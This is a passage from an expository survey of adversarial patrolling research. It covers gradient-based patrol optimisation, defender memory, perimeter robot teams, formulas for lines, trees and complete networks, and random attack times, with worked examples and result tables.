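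5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the score stops improving.
6. Do all of this from many random starting points and keep the best patrol.

Against a good patrol, several attacks are usually almost equally damaging. If step 3 reduced the damage from only the worst one, another would soon take its place, and the search would go back and forth between them. Regstar therefore reduces the damage from all the attacks close to the worst at the same time.

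### Counting travel times instead of routes

Steps 2 and 3 take most of the computation. The number of routes that reach the target in time grows exponentially with the attack time. Regstar avoids listing them by searching backwards from the target and merging routes as it goes.

The coin-flip patrol on the line A–X–B with attack time 4 is small enough to follow by hand. For target A, the backward search finds these probabilities of a first arrival:

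- From X, the defender reaches A in exactly one move with probability 1/2.
- From B, he reaches A in exactly two moves with probability 1/2, because he has to return to X and then turn towards A.
- From X, he reaches A in exactly three moves with probability 1/4, by going to B first.

If an attack on A starts as the defender leaves X for B, he has three time units left when he reaches B, so he catches the attacker with probability 1/2. If it starts as he leaves A for X, he has three units left at X and catches the attacker with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. These are the figures in the first table of this report, and one search from A gives all of them. A separate search for each starting move would repeat much of the work.

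On the line, each probability comes from a single route, but on the ring, two routes of two moves lead from a room to the one opposite, with probabilities *q*² and (1 − *q*)². The search keeps only their sum and uses it for every longer route through that room. The saving grows quickly with the attack time. On a map of 50 locations with three exits each, the search replaces billions of routes of 20 moves with at most 1,000 sums per target, one for each location and travel time.

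The search also skips the times between possible arrivals, which matters on street maps because some links are long. The best earlier algorithm, from 2018, could handle only about 100 locations in total, but it would have needed more than 3,000 artificial stops along the streets of the Montreal cash-machine map.

Klaška and colleagues show that the time for one step grows at most in proportion to the number of targets, the number of distinct travel times and roughly the cube of the number of moves between states. Doubling the number of memory values at every location quadruples the number of moves, so it could make a step 64 times as slow.

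The method also covers defenders who sometimes overlook an attack. If a visit reveals an attack with probability 0.9, a second visit during the same attack counts for only a tenth as much as the first, because it helps only if the first visit missed the attack.

### Cash machines and offices

Klaška and colleagues first compared Regstar with the 2018 algorithm on random maps, each with ten targets on a square grid. Regstar improved 50 random patrols in about 100 to 200 seconds on every map. The older algorithm reached the 1,600-second time limit on some 7 × 7 grids and on all 9 × 9 grids, where links tend to be longer. When both finished, their patrols were about equally good.

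The Montreal map has 18 cash machines, each worth between 180 and 200, and a visit reveals an attack with probability between 0.8 and 1. The researchers ran Regstar from 100 random starting points for each memory size.

| Memory values per location | Best score | Average score | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 57 | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 75 | 70 | 79 seconds |
| 3 | 80 | 77 | 360 seconds |
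| 4 | 81 | 79 | 1,250 seconds |

The score is an amount of value, so a score of 64 corresponds to a protection value of about a third and a score of 81 to a little over 0.4. Adding a fourth memory value raised the score by one point and made each run three and a half times as long. The 100 runs with four memory values would take about 35 hours if run one after another.

Memory helped more in office buildings, where the defender has to go back along a corridor to get from one office to the next. Each floor had ten offices worth 100 each, and a visit revealed an attack with probability 0.9. Increasing the number of memory values from one to eight raised the best score from 27 to 52 on one floor, from 32 to 59 on two floors and from 29 to 56 on three. On the three-floor map, though, at most 5 per cent of runs came within 10 per cent of the best score at any memory size.

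A further test shows how hard it can be to find a perfect patrol, one that catches every attack, even when it exists. In the one-floor building, a round trip of all ten offices takes 112 time units. Klaška and colleagues set the attack time to 112 and let every visit to an office reveal any attack there, so a perfect patrol is possible but leaves no time for detours. The table shows their results from 500 runs per memory size and the resulting average computing time per perfect patrol.

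| Memory values per location | Best score | Runs that found a perfect patrol | Average time per run | Computing time per perfect patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | none | 9 seconds | – |
| 4 | 100 | 1.2% | 20 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 5 | 100 | 5.0% | 37 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 6 | 100 | 12.2% | 73 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 100 | 8.6% | 119 seconds | 23 minutes |

The defender needs at least four values because each of the four stops in the corridor has four links, and he has to leave by a different one on each of his four passes per round. With three values he can't keep track of which link to take next, and the best score drops to 55. One or two extra values make the search easier because more of the random starting points lead to a perfect patrol. Beyond that, the extra probabilities slow the search more than they help.

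### Faster and steadier climbing

With four memory values, only 1.2 per cent of the runs succeeded, and the researchers concluded that Regstar often produces a patrol worse than the best it could reach. In 2022, Brázdil and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm with machine learning tools.

One change was to the gradient calculation. Regstar worked forwards, tracking at every stage how the result depended on each of the probabilities. The new version first calculates the score and then works backwards from it, so it needs only one extra pass however many probabilities there are. For a two-floor office with eight memory values per location, this cut the time for a gradient from 186 seconds to 0.06 seconds. The speedup of three orders of magnitude that the paper reports applies only to the gradient. Calculating the score still takes about 0.8 seconds, so a complete step became about 200 times faster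 with eight memory values and 13 times faster with two.

The new version also adjusts probabilities differently. When Regstar cut a probability to zero, that move could be lost for the rest of the run. The new version adjusts unrestricted numbers and converts them into probabilities with the softmax formula, which always gives positive values that add up to 1. It sets very small probabilities to zero only when it scores the finished patrol. It also adds random noise to the gradient to help it escape poor solutions early on, and this noise shrinks over time.

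In 200 runs for each memory size on the two-floor office, the new version's scores clustered near the best one, while Regstar's varied widely. The new version's best patrol was also better than Regstar's at every memory size except eight, where the two were almost equal.

*RoSSO* (John, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) is a similar tool for roboticists that computes patrols without memory. It also handles teams, by giving each robot its own patrol and calculating the probability that at least one robot arrives in time. The robots do not react to one another, so the number of unknowns grows only in proportion to team size. But the program still has to check every combination of robot positions and target. With 12 locations, there are about 21,000 combinations for three robots and 3 million for five, so the researchers recommend it only for small teams.

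They also consider a defender who can lengthen the attack times, for example with better locks. In one example, the defender divides 108 minutes of attack time among 12 intersections in San Francisco. Gradient methods can't allocate time in whole minutes, so their algorithm adds one minute at a time to whichever intersection is currently worst protected. This gave each intersection between 6 and 11 minutes and improved the worst-case protection by 5 per cent compared with giving each one 9 minutes.

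### Where does the defender need memory?

Regstar gives every location the same number of memory values. On the office map, this wastes most of them, because the defender needs four values at each corridor stop but only one in each office, which has only one exit. Kůr and colleagues developed a method that automatically chooses where to add memory.

The method starts with a patrol without memory and looks at what prevents further improvement. On the line A–X–B with attack time 4, that patrol flips a coin at X. Going to one end more often would reduce the damage from an attack there, but the defender would then go to the other end less often. At 1/2 each, the two slopes are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the gradient method stops. Because of this conflict, the defender needs to behave differently at X at different times, so X should have a second memory value. A and B have only one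 exit each, so they have no such conflict, and the back-and-forth patrol needs no memory beyond the second value at X.

For larger maps, the method considers every attack whose damage is within 25 per cent of the worst. For each state, it works out which outgoing probabilities would have to rise and which would have to fall to reduce the damage from each attack, then groups the attacks that require the same changes. It gives the state one memory value for each group and restarts the optimisation with the new memory, repeating the process for as long as the patrol improves. In the tests, the researchers capped the total at 300 states, and when the method needed more, it kept the groups that accounted for the most damage.

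A simple rule can often do the same job. If the best patrol is a round trip that uses every link once in each direction, each location needs as many memory values as it has links. But the right number also depends on the attack times. Kůr and colleagues give the example of a hall with three rooms around it, where every move takes one time unit. If all three attack times are 6, the defender visits the rooms in turn and needs three memory values in the hall, one for each link. If they are 4, 8 and 8, the defender has to return to the first room after each visit to another room, and so needs four values in the hall and two in the first room.

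The researchers compared their method with the one-value-per-link rule and with equal memory everywhere, on more than 50 maps. They ran each combination 200 times, for up to 180 seconds per run.

| Type of map | What worked best |
|---|---|
| Offices, two floors | The automatic method and the link rule both found the perfect patrol, and equal memory never did |
| Star with a hall and four rooms, one with a shorter attack time | The automatic method found the perfect patrol consistently, and the link rule gave too little memory |
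| Open terrain with 33 locations | Low memory was enough, and the link rule added so much that it found no good patrols |
| Airport with 19 halls | The link rule and equal memory with four values both did better than the automatic method |

The airport test comes from *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Klaška, Musil and colleagues, 2022), which is about a different kind of game, in which an attack's damage grows until the defender arrives. Every hall in its airports has two gates. Kůr and colleagues attribute the poor result to the damage having no upper limit. A patrol without memory can then be extremely bad and slow to improve, so the automatic method loses time in its first round. They expect that capping the damage would help, but they did not test this.

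The link rule also had an advantage on the office and airport maps, because the best known patrol there is a round trip, which needs exactly the memory that the rule provides. Someone who doesn't already know what the best patrol looks like can't count on the rule to suit it. The automatic method has limits too. On a star with one more room, only a variant that began each round from the previous patrol found the perfect one, and on most other maps this variant did no better than starting afresh.

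*Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting* (John, Díaz-García and colleagues, 2026) adds memory differently. The method first optimises a patrol without memory, then splits its locations into several states and optimises again, while keeping the average use of every link the same. Memory therefore changes only the order of the defender's moves. Locations that the defender visits more often get more memory. On random ten-location maps, each further increase in memory brought a smaller gain.

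Memory helped most on maps with few direct links, as in the office tests. On a map of an indoor site at the University of Coimbra, with 18 locations and an attack time of 159 seconds, it raised the probability of catching an attack from 6 to 26 per cent. On a map of San Francisco where all 12 locations were directly linked to each other, memory raised the probability only from 17.3 to 18.1 per cent. After the researchers removed all links longer than four minutes, memory raised it from 7.3 to 9.4 per cent.

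These figures assume a weaker attacker than Regstar does. He sees where the defender is but not the defender's memory value, and takes no account of the moves that led there. An attacker who remembers the defender's last few moves could often work out the memory value and choose a better moment to attack, so the protection would be lower. The researchers present the hidden memory as a form of deception. Someone who records how often the defender takes each link in the Coimbra patrol will infer a patrol without memory, and will expect a 6 per cent chance of being caught when the actual chance is 26 per cent.

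### What a good score leaves open

None of these methods guarantees the best patrol, or one within any given distance of it. They stop when no small change helps, even though a completely different patrol may be much better. More computing time and more random starting points make a good result more likely but don't guarantee one, and the hardness results described earlier rule out a fast method that always comes close enough to the best patrol.

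A computer can, however, calculate the finished patrol's score exactly, and this score never overstates the protection. The defender therefore knows what his patrol guarantees, but not how much a better one could add.

In the one-floor office with attack time 100, Regstar's best patrol scored 52, well below the upper limit of 90. The defender needs at least 10 time units per office, 5 to go in and 5 to come out, so in 100 units he makes at most ten visits on average, one for each office. Each visit reveals an attack with probability 0.9, which gives the limit of 90. The best possible score lies somewhere between 52 and 90, and Regstar can't narrow that range. When a patrol's score reaches the upper limit, as in the test with attack time 112, that patrol is optimal and the defender can stop searching.

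### When the map changes during a patrol

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* criticises precomputed patrols because they require a lot of computation in advance and any change to the environment invalidates them. For example, streets close, traffic slows down, and a warehouse is worth less once it is empty. Brázdil and colleagues addressed this problem in their 2022 paper. Recalculating the patrol quickly is not enough, because switching from one patrol to another can be dangerous even if both are good.

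Suppose three targets form a triangle, each link takes two time units to walk and an attack takes six. A defender who keeps walking clockwise, from target 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, catches every attack. If the street closes in the direction from 2 to 3, walking anticlockwise is still possible and also catches every attack, but the defender can miss an attack while switching direction. Suppose the attacker strikes target 3 when the defender is halfway from 3 to 1, and the street closes two time units later, when he is halfway from 1 to 2. He turns round at 2 and goes back through 1 to 3, arriving seven time units after the attack began, which is one unit too late.

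Brázdil and colleagues call this a security hole. They measure it as the extra loss, beyond what the worse of the two patrols already allows, if the map changes at the worst possible moment. To keep it small, they start the new optimisation from the old patrol instead of a random one. The two patrols then tend to be similar, and a memory value is more likely to mean the same thing in both.

The test used 15 locations in central Vancouver, where the original patrol scored 42.1. The table shows averages over ten changed maps after 400 optimisation steps, on a scale where the most valuable target is worth 100.

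| Change | Score, starting from the old patrol | Score, random start | Security hole, starting from the old patrol | Security hole, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link removed | 42.1 | 40.9 | 1.3 | 34.5 |
| Eight links removed | 40.9 | 40.5 | 11.8 | 34.4 |
| Target values changed by up to 5% | 43.8 | 42.7 | 6.9 | 33.7 |
| Target values changed by up to 30% | 52.9 | 54.0 | 15.2 | 40.0 |

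When one link is removed from the map, a patrol computed from a random start looks almost as good as one computed from the old patrol. But during the switch to the new patrol, protection falls from about 41 to about 6 at its lowest point, when an attack is almost certain to succeed. Starting from the old patrol avoids nearly all of this drop. After large changes to the map, a random start sometimes gives a slightly better patrol, but protection still drops much more during the switch.

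Fifty steps were usually enough, and they take less than 6 seconds at an average of 0.11 seconds per step. When target values changed by up to 5 per cent, the score after 50 steps was 43.4 and the hole was 2.8. Another 350 steps raised the score by only 0.4 but more than doubled the hole, because the new patrol moved further from the old one. A defender who expects frequent changes may therefore do better to stop early.

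If the old patrol is still possible on the new map, the defender can also keep an attacker from predicting when he will change patrols. Each time he arrives at a location, he switches to the new patrol with a small probability and otherwise continues with the old one. Brázdil and colleagues prove that switching this way can bring the hole as close as the defender likes to the loss from using the old patrol on the new map for a while. For the changes in target values in Vancouver, that loss was only 1.2.

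However, the switch can be slow. With a switching probability of 0.001 at each location, the guarantee limits the hole to about 7.4, but it allows the switch to take, on average, up to 1,000 times as long as travelling the longest link. If that link were one kilometre long, the defender might drive up to 1,000 kilometres before switching. The bound is calculated as if he could switch at every time unit, but he can switch only when he reaches a location, so the real hole should be smaller. He can't use this method in the triangle, because the old patrol needs the street that has closed.

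## On which networks can good patrols be found by formula or fast algorithm?

Gradient methods work on any map, but they can't measure how far a patrol is from the best one. On some layouts, a formula or fast algorithm can do this. Such methods exist for fully connected networks and closed perimeters even when the attacker watches every move. The exact formulas for lines, stars and trees assume an attacker who cannot see the defender.

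### Planning by the clock on fully connected networks

If the defender can reach any target in one step, he can decide where to go from the step number alone, as the guard with the five doors did. He can combine several such plans by picking one at random at each step, with fixed odds, and going to the target it gives for that step. Switching between plans doesn't disrupt them, because none depends on where he has been. If a plan has protection value *v* on its own targets and he follows it with probability *w* at each step, he protects those targets with probability at least *w* × *v*.

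Brázdil and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea in 2015. It groups the targets by attack time, finds a plan for each group, and sets the odds so that every group gets the same protection. Suppose six doors have attack time 2 and three doors have attack time 3:

- The defender splits the six doors into two sets of three, one for odd steps and one for even steps, and picks a door at random from the set that is due. On its own, this plan protects each of the six doors with probability 1/3.
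- He visits the other three doors in turn, which protects them fully.
- At each step he follows the plan for the six doors with probability 3/4 and the plan for the three doors with probability 1/4. Every door then has a protection of 1/4.

Counting visits gives the same limit, 1/(6/2 + 3/3) = 1/4, so no patrol does better.

The algorithm needs an extra step when the attack time does not divide the number of doors. With five doors of attack time 3, it puts three doors in a loop and has two left over. In every three steps, the plan for the two leftover doors gives each of them one step, and in the third step the defender tosses a coin between them. If he follows the three-door loop with probability *w*, he protects its doors with probability *w*. An attack on a leftover door succeeds only if he misses the door at its own step, with probability *w*, and at the shared step, with probability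 (1 + *w*)/2. Equal protection requires

*w* = 1 − *w*(1 + *w*)/2, which gives *w* = (√17 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.562.

The limit from counting visits is 0.6, and a guard who picks a door at random at every step gets 0.488.

Larger numbers can leave a remainder several times in a row, and each remainder adds one unknown and one equation. As in Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the remainders shrink quickly, so the running time depends on how many digits the number of doors has, not on the number itself. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with about 710 quadrillion targets and an attack time of about 37 quadrillion steps. A computer solved the 30 equations this requires in a fraction of a second. The resulting protection is 0.05247, against a limit of 0.05248.

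When no group leaves a remainder, the patrols reach the limit from counting visits. For groups with a remainder, Brázdil and colleagues conjecture that their plan for a single attack time is also optimal, but they report a proof only for attack time 2.

With mixed attack times, the combined patrol can be far from optimal. In the earlier example of four targets with attack times 2, 4, 8 and 8, a fixed order catches every attack. The algorithm instead makes three groups and draws one at random at each step. Even with the best probabilities, 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27, it protects each target with probability only 0.71, because the random draws sometimes leave a target unvisited for too long.

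The method also needs nearly all the links, because the defender may switch between groups at any step. For the five doors with attack times 2 and 3, the earlier theorem on which links a network needs implies that the defender needs 17 of the 20 one-way links to reach the best value of 1/2. The value falls below 1/2 if any two doors have no direct link in either direction.

### Software updates and millions of cameras

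Computer networks are fully connected, unlike most physical sites. Brázdil and colleagues extended the method in 2018 to targets of unequal value, teams of defenders and visits that may miss an attack. One application is protecting software from people who tamper with it on their own computers. Tampering takes time because the attacker has to analyse the program first, and if the server replaces key parts of the program before he finishes, he has to start again. The server can send only a limited number of updates at once, so scheduling them is a patrolling problem in which the targets are pieces of software on customers' machines and each update is a visit.

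The researchers tested the method on a simulated camera network. Programs take 0.1 seconds to check an image and notice an intruder with probability 0.7. There are three types of camera:

| Cameras in the smallest network | Time an intrusion takes | Loss if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000,000 | 20 seconds | $100,000 |
| 500,000 | 2 minutes | $130,000 |
| 300,000 | 15 minutes | $400,000 |

The largest of the 200 networks had three times as many cameras, more than 23 million. With 6,000 programs, the computed patrols kept the attacker's expected gain within one dollar of the theoretical limit in every network. Solving the equations took less than a second each time.

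A simpler patrol, which draws cameras independently at every step with fixed odds, was worse by $157 to $740, less than 1 per cent of the attacker's expected gain of roughly $90,000 to $96,000. The difference is small because, even in the smallest network, the programs can check only about one in six of the cheapest cameras during a 20-second intrusion, so independent draws rarely repeat a recent check. The difference was larger when a few dozen programs had to protect mainly the most valuable cameras, where intrusions take 15 minutes, and the simpler patrol needed about 25 per cent more programs to give the same protection.

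This approach works best when many targets share the same attack time and value. If every target had a different attack time, each group would contain one target, and a single defender would again be choosing targets independently with fixed probabilities.

### Robots on a closed fence

On a closed perimeter, the defenders can't move instantly between targets, but every part of the fence can be alike. As on the ring of ten rooms, an intruder who watches a robot that never turns round can start an attack just behind it.

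To prevent this, Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka, in *Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings*, make the robots turn at random. Their model divides the fence into segments that a robot crosses in one time step, and spaces the robots evenly. At each step, the robots all continue in the same direction with probability *p* or all turn around with probability 1 − *p*. Turning around takes one step.

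Because the robots move together, all the gaps between neighbouring robots look the same at all times, except that a turn produces a mirror image. The intruder therefore gains nothing by waiting or by choosing one gap over another. He chooses only how far from the robots to start, and the robots choose only *p*.

Suppose there are 15 segments between neighbouring robots, an attack takes 8 steps, and the robots are walking clockwise. In each gap, one robot is walking into the gap and the other is walking away from it. If the first robot keeps going, it covers the nearest eight segments in time. The second robot has to turn back to reach the other seven. The farthest of these is seven segments behind it, so the robot arrives in time only if it turns at once and then walks straight for seven steps. The probability of this is

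(1 − *p*) × *p*⁷,

which is largest at *p* = 7/8, where it is 0.049. Every other segment is safer at that value of *p*, so this is the best the robots can do with a single turning probability.

In shorter gaps, a robot can reach the same segment in time by several different sequences of turns. The algorithm adds up their probabilities step by step, which gives a curve for each segment showing how the chance of reaching it in time depends on *p*. The best *p* lies where one of these curves peaks or two of them cross, so the algorithm only has to check those points. The running time grows with the cube of the number of segments per robot, so lengthening the fence and adding robots in proportion does not increase it. Shortening each gap from 15 segments to 9 raises the protection from 0.05 to 0.42.

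The method is useful only for a limited range of attack times. If an attack takes less than about half the time a robot needs to cross a gap, some segment is always out of reach, so the protection is zero. If it takes the full crossing time, robots that never turn catch every intruder.

Rough ground doesn't matter, because the segments are measured in travel time, but a single weak gate does. If one gate on the fence in the example took only 6 steps to break through, the intruder could wait until both neighbouring robots were eight segments from it, and neither could reach him in time, whatever the value of *p*. The team would do better to leave one robot at the gate and spread the others out, but then the gaps between robots would no longer be alike.

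### When the team loses a robot

The symmetry also breaks when a robot stops to deal with an intruder. Sless Lin, Agmon and Kraus (2019), in *Multi-robot adversarial patrolling*, study a pair of attackers who exploit this. The second attacks if a robot catches the first and leaves the patrol.

Suppose four robots are 30 segments apart on a fence of 120 segments, and an attack takes 21 steps. When one robot drops out, the other three should spread out to 40 segments apart. This is quickest if the missing robot's two neighbours each walk 10 segments towards its place while the opposite robot stays where it is. But an intruder who knows this can attack 15 segments from the waiting robot. The nearest other robot is walking away from him, and the waiting robot doesn't move for at least 10 steps. It then has at most 11 steps to cover 15 segments, so the attack is certain to succeed.

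The robots therefore have to regroup unpredictably and still reach the right places at the same time. Random turns at each step can't guarantee that, so each robot picks a complete path at random from those that end at its new position on time. The robots can no longer share a single *p*, because each has a different distance to go and needs its own probabilities. The number of paths grows exponentially with the time allowed, but Sless Lin and colleagues show that they can discard most paths without making the result worse. They tested the method on fences of up to 84 segments.

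The robot that has dropped out must also keep watching part of the fence for a while. In the example, there are at first 18 segments around it that no other robot can reach in time, and the number of such segments falls to zero over the next nine steps.

If the robots know exactly when the second attack will come, they can catch it with probability 1/2. If it can come at any time in a long but limited period, the probability falls to the attack time divided by twice the new spacing, which is 21/80, or 0.26, in the example. If the period has no limit, any fixed regrouping time leaves weak points, so the robots have to choose that time at random too. All these figures assume that the attackers choose places and times in advance and do not adjust their plan after the first attack.

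### Short attacks on any map

If the attacker can't see the defender, two simple bounds are often enough to find the exact value of the game. The defender can use a patrol that covers every place evenly, which guarantees a minimum level of protection. The attacker can choose at random among places that no patrol can cover together, which limits the protection any patrol can provide. If the two bounds are equal, both plans are optimal.

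When the attack time is 2, good patrols can be found by a fast algorithm on any network. A defender who goes back and forth between two neighbouring locations protects both completely. During an attack, any patrol visits at most two locations, and they must be neighbours. The patrolling game therefore reduces to a small one in which the defender picks a link and the attacker picks a location, with the time of attack fixed. *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* shows that a linear programme solves this game quickly.

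Suppose there are five rooms. A and E are connected, B, C and D are all connected to one another, and a few more doors join the two groups. The defender goes back and forth between A and E with probability 2/5, and between each pair of the other three rooms with probability 1/5. His patrol then includes each room with probability 2/5, which matches the limit from counting visits.

The same reduction works when the targets have unequal values, because the values only change the payoffs in the small game. It fails when attack times are unequal. If an attack on some rooms takes three steps, a defender who circles through three rooms can protect all of them, so choosing a single link is no longer enough.

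### Patrols that must repeat

A guard may have to finish each round where he left his car, or after a fixed time because his sniffer dog needs a rest. *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* works out how this affects his chance of intercepting an attack on a line where every location is a target and the attack time is 2.

If the period is even, the requirement does not hurt the defender, because going back and forth fits any even period. If it is odd, he must stand still at least once in each round, because every move takes him between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered location, so he can return to his starting point only after an even number of moves. The attacker can exploit this pause. The table compares a period of three steps with the best case.

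| Locations in a row | Even period or no fixed period | Period of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 6 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 7 | 0.250 | 0.238 |

With seven locations and a period of 3, there are 21 possible attacks, one for each location and starting time. A patrol without a pause would catch six of them, but the pause reduces this to five, or about 0.238 of the total. A line with an odd number of locations has some slack because the links that cover it must overlap. With five locations this slack makes up for the pause, but with seven it does so only if the period is longer.

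On these lines, k defenders give k times the protection of one, as long as there are at most half as many defenders as locations. Longer attacks are much harder to analyse. Alpern and colleagues describe the 2016 solution for general attack times on a line as very complicated.

### Borders, pipelines and trees

The formulas are simpler if the attacker can strike anywhere along a link, as on a pipeline. Let *L* be the total length of the network and *d* the attack time, and let the defender travel one unit of length per unit of time. On a ring, the defender's best strategy is to circle from a random starting point, which catches an attack with probability *d*/*L*. This matches the limit *d*/*n* found by counting visits, with length replacing the number of targets.

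On a straight line, the defender passes each inner point twice per round trip but reaches each end only once. The best protection falls to *d*/(*L* + *d*). For a length of 1 and an attack time of 1/2, the best protection is 1/2 on the ring and 1/3 on the line, so cutting the ring at one point reduces protection by a third.

A tree is a network without loops, so every branch ends in a dead end. A full tour of a tree has length 2*L* and passes most points twice. Near a dead end, the two passes come so close together that a single attack can span both, and the second pass adds little. Alpern and colleagues therefore add another tour of the outer parts. A point belongs to these parts if cutting the tree there would separate a piece shorter than *d*/2, which the defender can walk to the end of and back in less than the attack time. If the outer parts have total length *E*, the extended tour has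 length 2(*L* + *E*) and visits every point twice, at least *d* apart. With a random starting point, the defender catches an attack with probability at least

*d* / (*L* + *E*).

In a star with arms of lengths 6, 6, 2 and 1 and an attack time of 6, the outer parts are the last 3 units of each long arm and the whole of each short arm, so *E* = 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9. The total length is 15, so the protection is 6/(15 + 9) = 0.25. Repeating the plain tour gives only 6/30 = 0.20 at the dead ends. Waiting at every dead end for the length of an attack gives 6/27 ≈ 0.22, because it wastes time on the short arms.

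Alpern and colleagues proved that this patrol is optimal on many trees, including stars in which no arm makes up more than half of the total length, and conjectured that it is optimal on all trees. *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks* (Bui and Lidbetter, 2022) proved the conjecture by constructing an attack that works on any tree. The attacker starts at a random time within a very long period. He strikes the outer parts twice as often, relative to their length, as the rest of the tree, and within them he strikes only at dead ends. However the defender patrols, he catches these attacks at an average rate of at most *d*/(*L* + *E*), apart from small gains at the beginning and end of the period. These gains shrink as the period grows. With attack time 6, a period of 1,800 time units brings the attacker within 0.01 of the best possible result. Bui and Lidbetter believe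 that an exactly optimal attack always exists, but they have not proved it.

Alpern and colleagues disproved an older conjecture that the plain tour of a tree, with protection *d*/(2*L*), is optimal once the attack time is at least the longest distance between two points of the tree. Their counterexample is a star whose arms have lengths 6, 1 and 1. With attack time 7, the plain tour gives protection 7/16 (0.44), while the extended tour gives 7/15 (0.47).

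The formula for trees requires every point to have the same value and the same attack time. If attack times differ, the defender can use the shortest one in the formula and still be guaranteed the calculated protection, but a patrol that visits more often the targets that are quickest to attack might do better.

### Networks with loops

For networks with loops, the known formulas cover only short attacks. Alpern and colleagues show that the value on a network without dead ends is *d*/*L* if the attack time is no longer than the shortest loop. The defender follows a tour that uses every link twice and never turns straight back, so he can't return to a point before completing a loop.

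Bui and Lidbetter extend this range for networks in which every pair of junctions has a direct link. With four junctions and six links of length 1, the shortest loop has length 3. Removing two links that don't share a junction leaves a closed loop of length 4, and there are three such loops. The defender picks one at random and circles it from a random starting point. Each link belongs to two of the loops, so he catches an attack in the middle of a link with probability 2/3 × *d*/4 = *d*/6, and an attack at a junction with a higher probability. This is the best possible for attack times up to 4. For attack times above 4 and up to 6, Bui and Lidbetter prove that the value is less than *d*/6 but do not determine it.

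## What if the attack time is random, chosen by the attacker or misjudged?

The patrols so far rely on a known attack time for each target. In practice the defender has to estimate it, and burglars differ in skill and equipment. Overestimating is dangerous because the defender's guarantee can disappear entirely if an attack takes less time than he assumed. If it takes longer, the guarantee still holds, because every visit that would have come in time still does.

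### When the estimate is off by one

On the line A–X–B, a defender who goes back and forth returns to each end every 4 time units. He catches every attack that takes 4 units, but an attack that takes 3 succeeds if it starts as he leaves. If he flips a coin at X instead, he catches the best-timed attack on either end with probability 1/2, whether it takes 3 or 4 units, because he arrives after either 3 units or at least 5.

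The defender can also choose something in between. Suppose he remembers which end he came from, turns back to it at X with probability *r*, and otherwise goes on to the other end. Two attacks on A decide how well this works:

- The attacker strikes as the defender leaves A. The defender returns after 2 units with probability *r*, or after 4 units, by way of B, with probability (1 − *r*)². The second route is in time only if the attack takes 4.
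- The attacker strikes as the defender leaves X for B. The defender returns to X and goes on to A with probability 1 − *r*, which is in time for both attacks.

If *r* is at most 1/2, the protection value is therefore *r* for the shorter attack and 1 − *r* for the longer one.

| Patrol | Attack takes 3 | Attack takes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Back and forth (*r* = 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Turns back one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 |
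| Coin flip (*r* = 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The defender loses as much against a slow attacker as he gains against a fast one. If he thinks an attack time of 4 units is more likely, going back and forth is still better than the coin flip.

The same thing happens when travel plays no part. For ten doors with attack time 5, the best patrol goes through five pairs of cameras in a fixed order, checking one camera at random from each pair, and protects each door with probability 1/2. If a break-in takes only four steps, the attacker can choose a door from the pair that was just checked, and the protection falls to zero. If the guard instead picks any camera at random at every step, the probability of protection only falls from 0.41 to 0.34.

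A cautious defender can plan for the shortest attack he thinks possible. On the line, this halves his protection if attacks actually take 4 units. Several groups have instead studied models with no single, known attack time.

### Random attack times

*A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times* (Lin, Atkinson and colleagues, 2013) gives each target a probability distribution of attack times, which both players know. A defender who arrives one time unit late then misses some of the attacks instead of all of them. The attacker cannot see the defender. He either picks targets with probabilities the defender knows, or picks the target that is worst for the defender.

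Against an attacker with known probabilities, the best patrol is a fixed cycle. A linear programme can find it by considering every combination of times since the last visit to each target. The number of combinations grows so fast that this method could find the optimum only for up to 7 fully connected targets, or 14 on a line.

For larger maps they use an index, which scores how urgently each target needs a visit. Imagine that each target has to pay for its visits. Fewer visits save money but let more attacks through. A target's index after *k* steps without a visit is the price at which a visit every *k* steps and a visit every *k* + 1 steps would be equally good:

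*W*(*k*) = *c* × *p* × (*k* × *m*ₖ₊₁ − (*m*₁ + … + *m*ₖ)).

Here *c* is the loss from a successful attack, *p* is the probability that the attacker picks this target, and *m*ₜ is the probability that an attack is complete if it began at a random moment between *t* − 1 and *t* steps ago. The index rises until the defender visits the target, then drops. On a fully connected network, the defender goes to the target with the highest index.

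Suppose the attacker picks target 1 with probability 0.1 and needs 2 steps there, or picks target 2 with probability 0.9 and needs 2.5 steps. The defender loses 1 for each successful attack. A target has index 0 when the defender has just visited it. After two steps without a visit, the index is 0.2 for target 1 and 0.9 for target 2. Under the rule, the defender therefore alternates between the targets and catches every attack.

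If some links are missing, a defender who looks only one move ahead can get stuck in a dead end, so he has to compare routes of several moves. Choosing the route with the smallest total index for the targets left unvisited works better than choosing the one with the largest total index for the targets visited. In the two-target example, a defender who looks two moves ahead and maximises the visited total stays at target 1 for an extra step, because the index of target 2 then grows to 2.25 and increases his total. He lets 15 per cent of attacks through. On lines of six targets, with routes of three moves, minimising the unvisited total let through 0.5 per cent more attacks than the optimum on average, while maximising the visited total let through 4.2 per cent more.

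An attacker who picks the target that is worst for the defender would exploit any single cycle, so the defender needs a random mixture of cycles. Lin and colleagues build one in rounds. In each round, the index rule produces a cycle that does well against the attacker's past choices, and the attacker then picks the best target against the cycles produced so far. They also add cycles that each concentrate on one target, so that no target goes unvisited, and solve a small linear programme to find the best mixture.

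Wherever the researchers could compute the optimal patrol, the mixture let through on average less than 1 per cent more attacks than that patrol, and it took at most 9 seconds to compute. On maps of 18 targets, it stayed on average within 2.5 per cent of a lower limit on the attacks any patrol must let through. On a line of six targets, going back and forth let through 21 per cent more attacks than the optimum, or about 48 in 100 if the best patrol misses 40.

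The researchers proved that their method is optimal only in special cases, such as two targets with whole-number attack times. But they can compute the lower limit for each map, which shows how much a better patrol could still gain. Gradient methods for attackers who observe the patrol usually can't do this.

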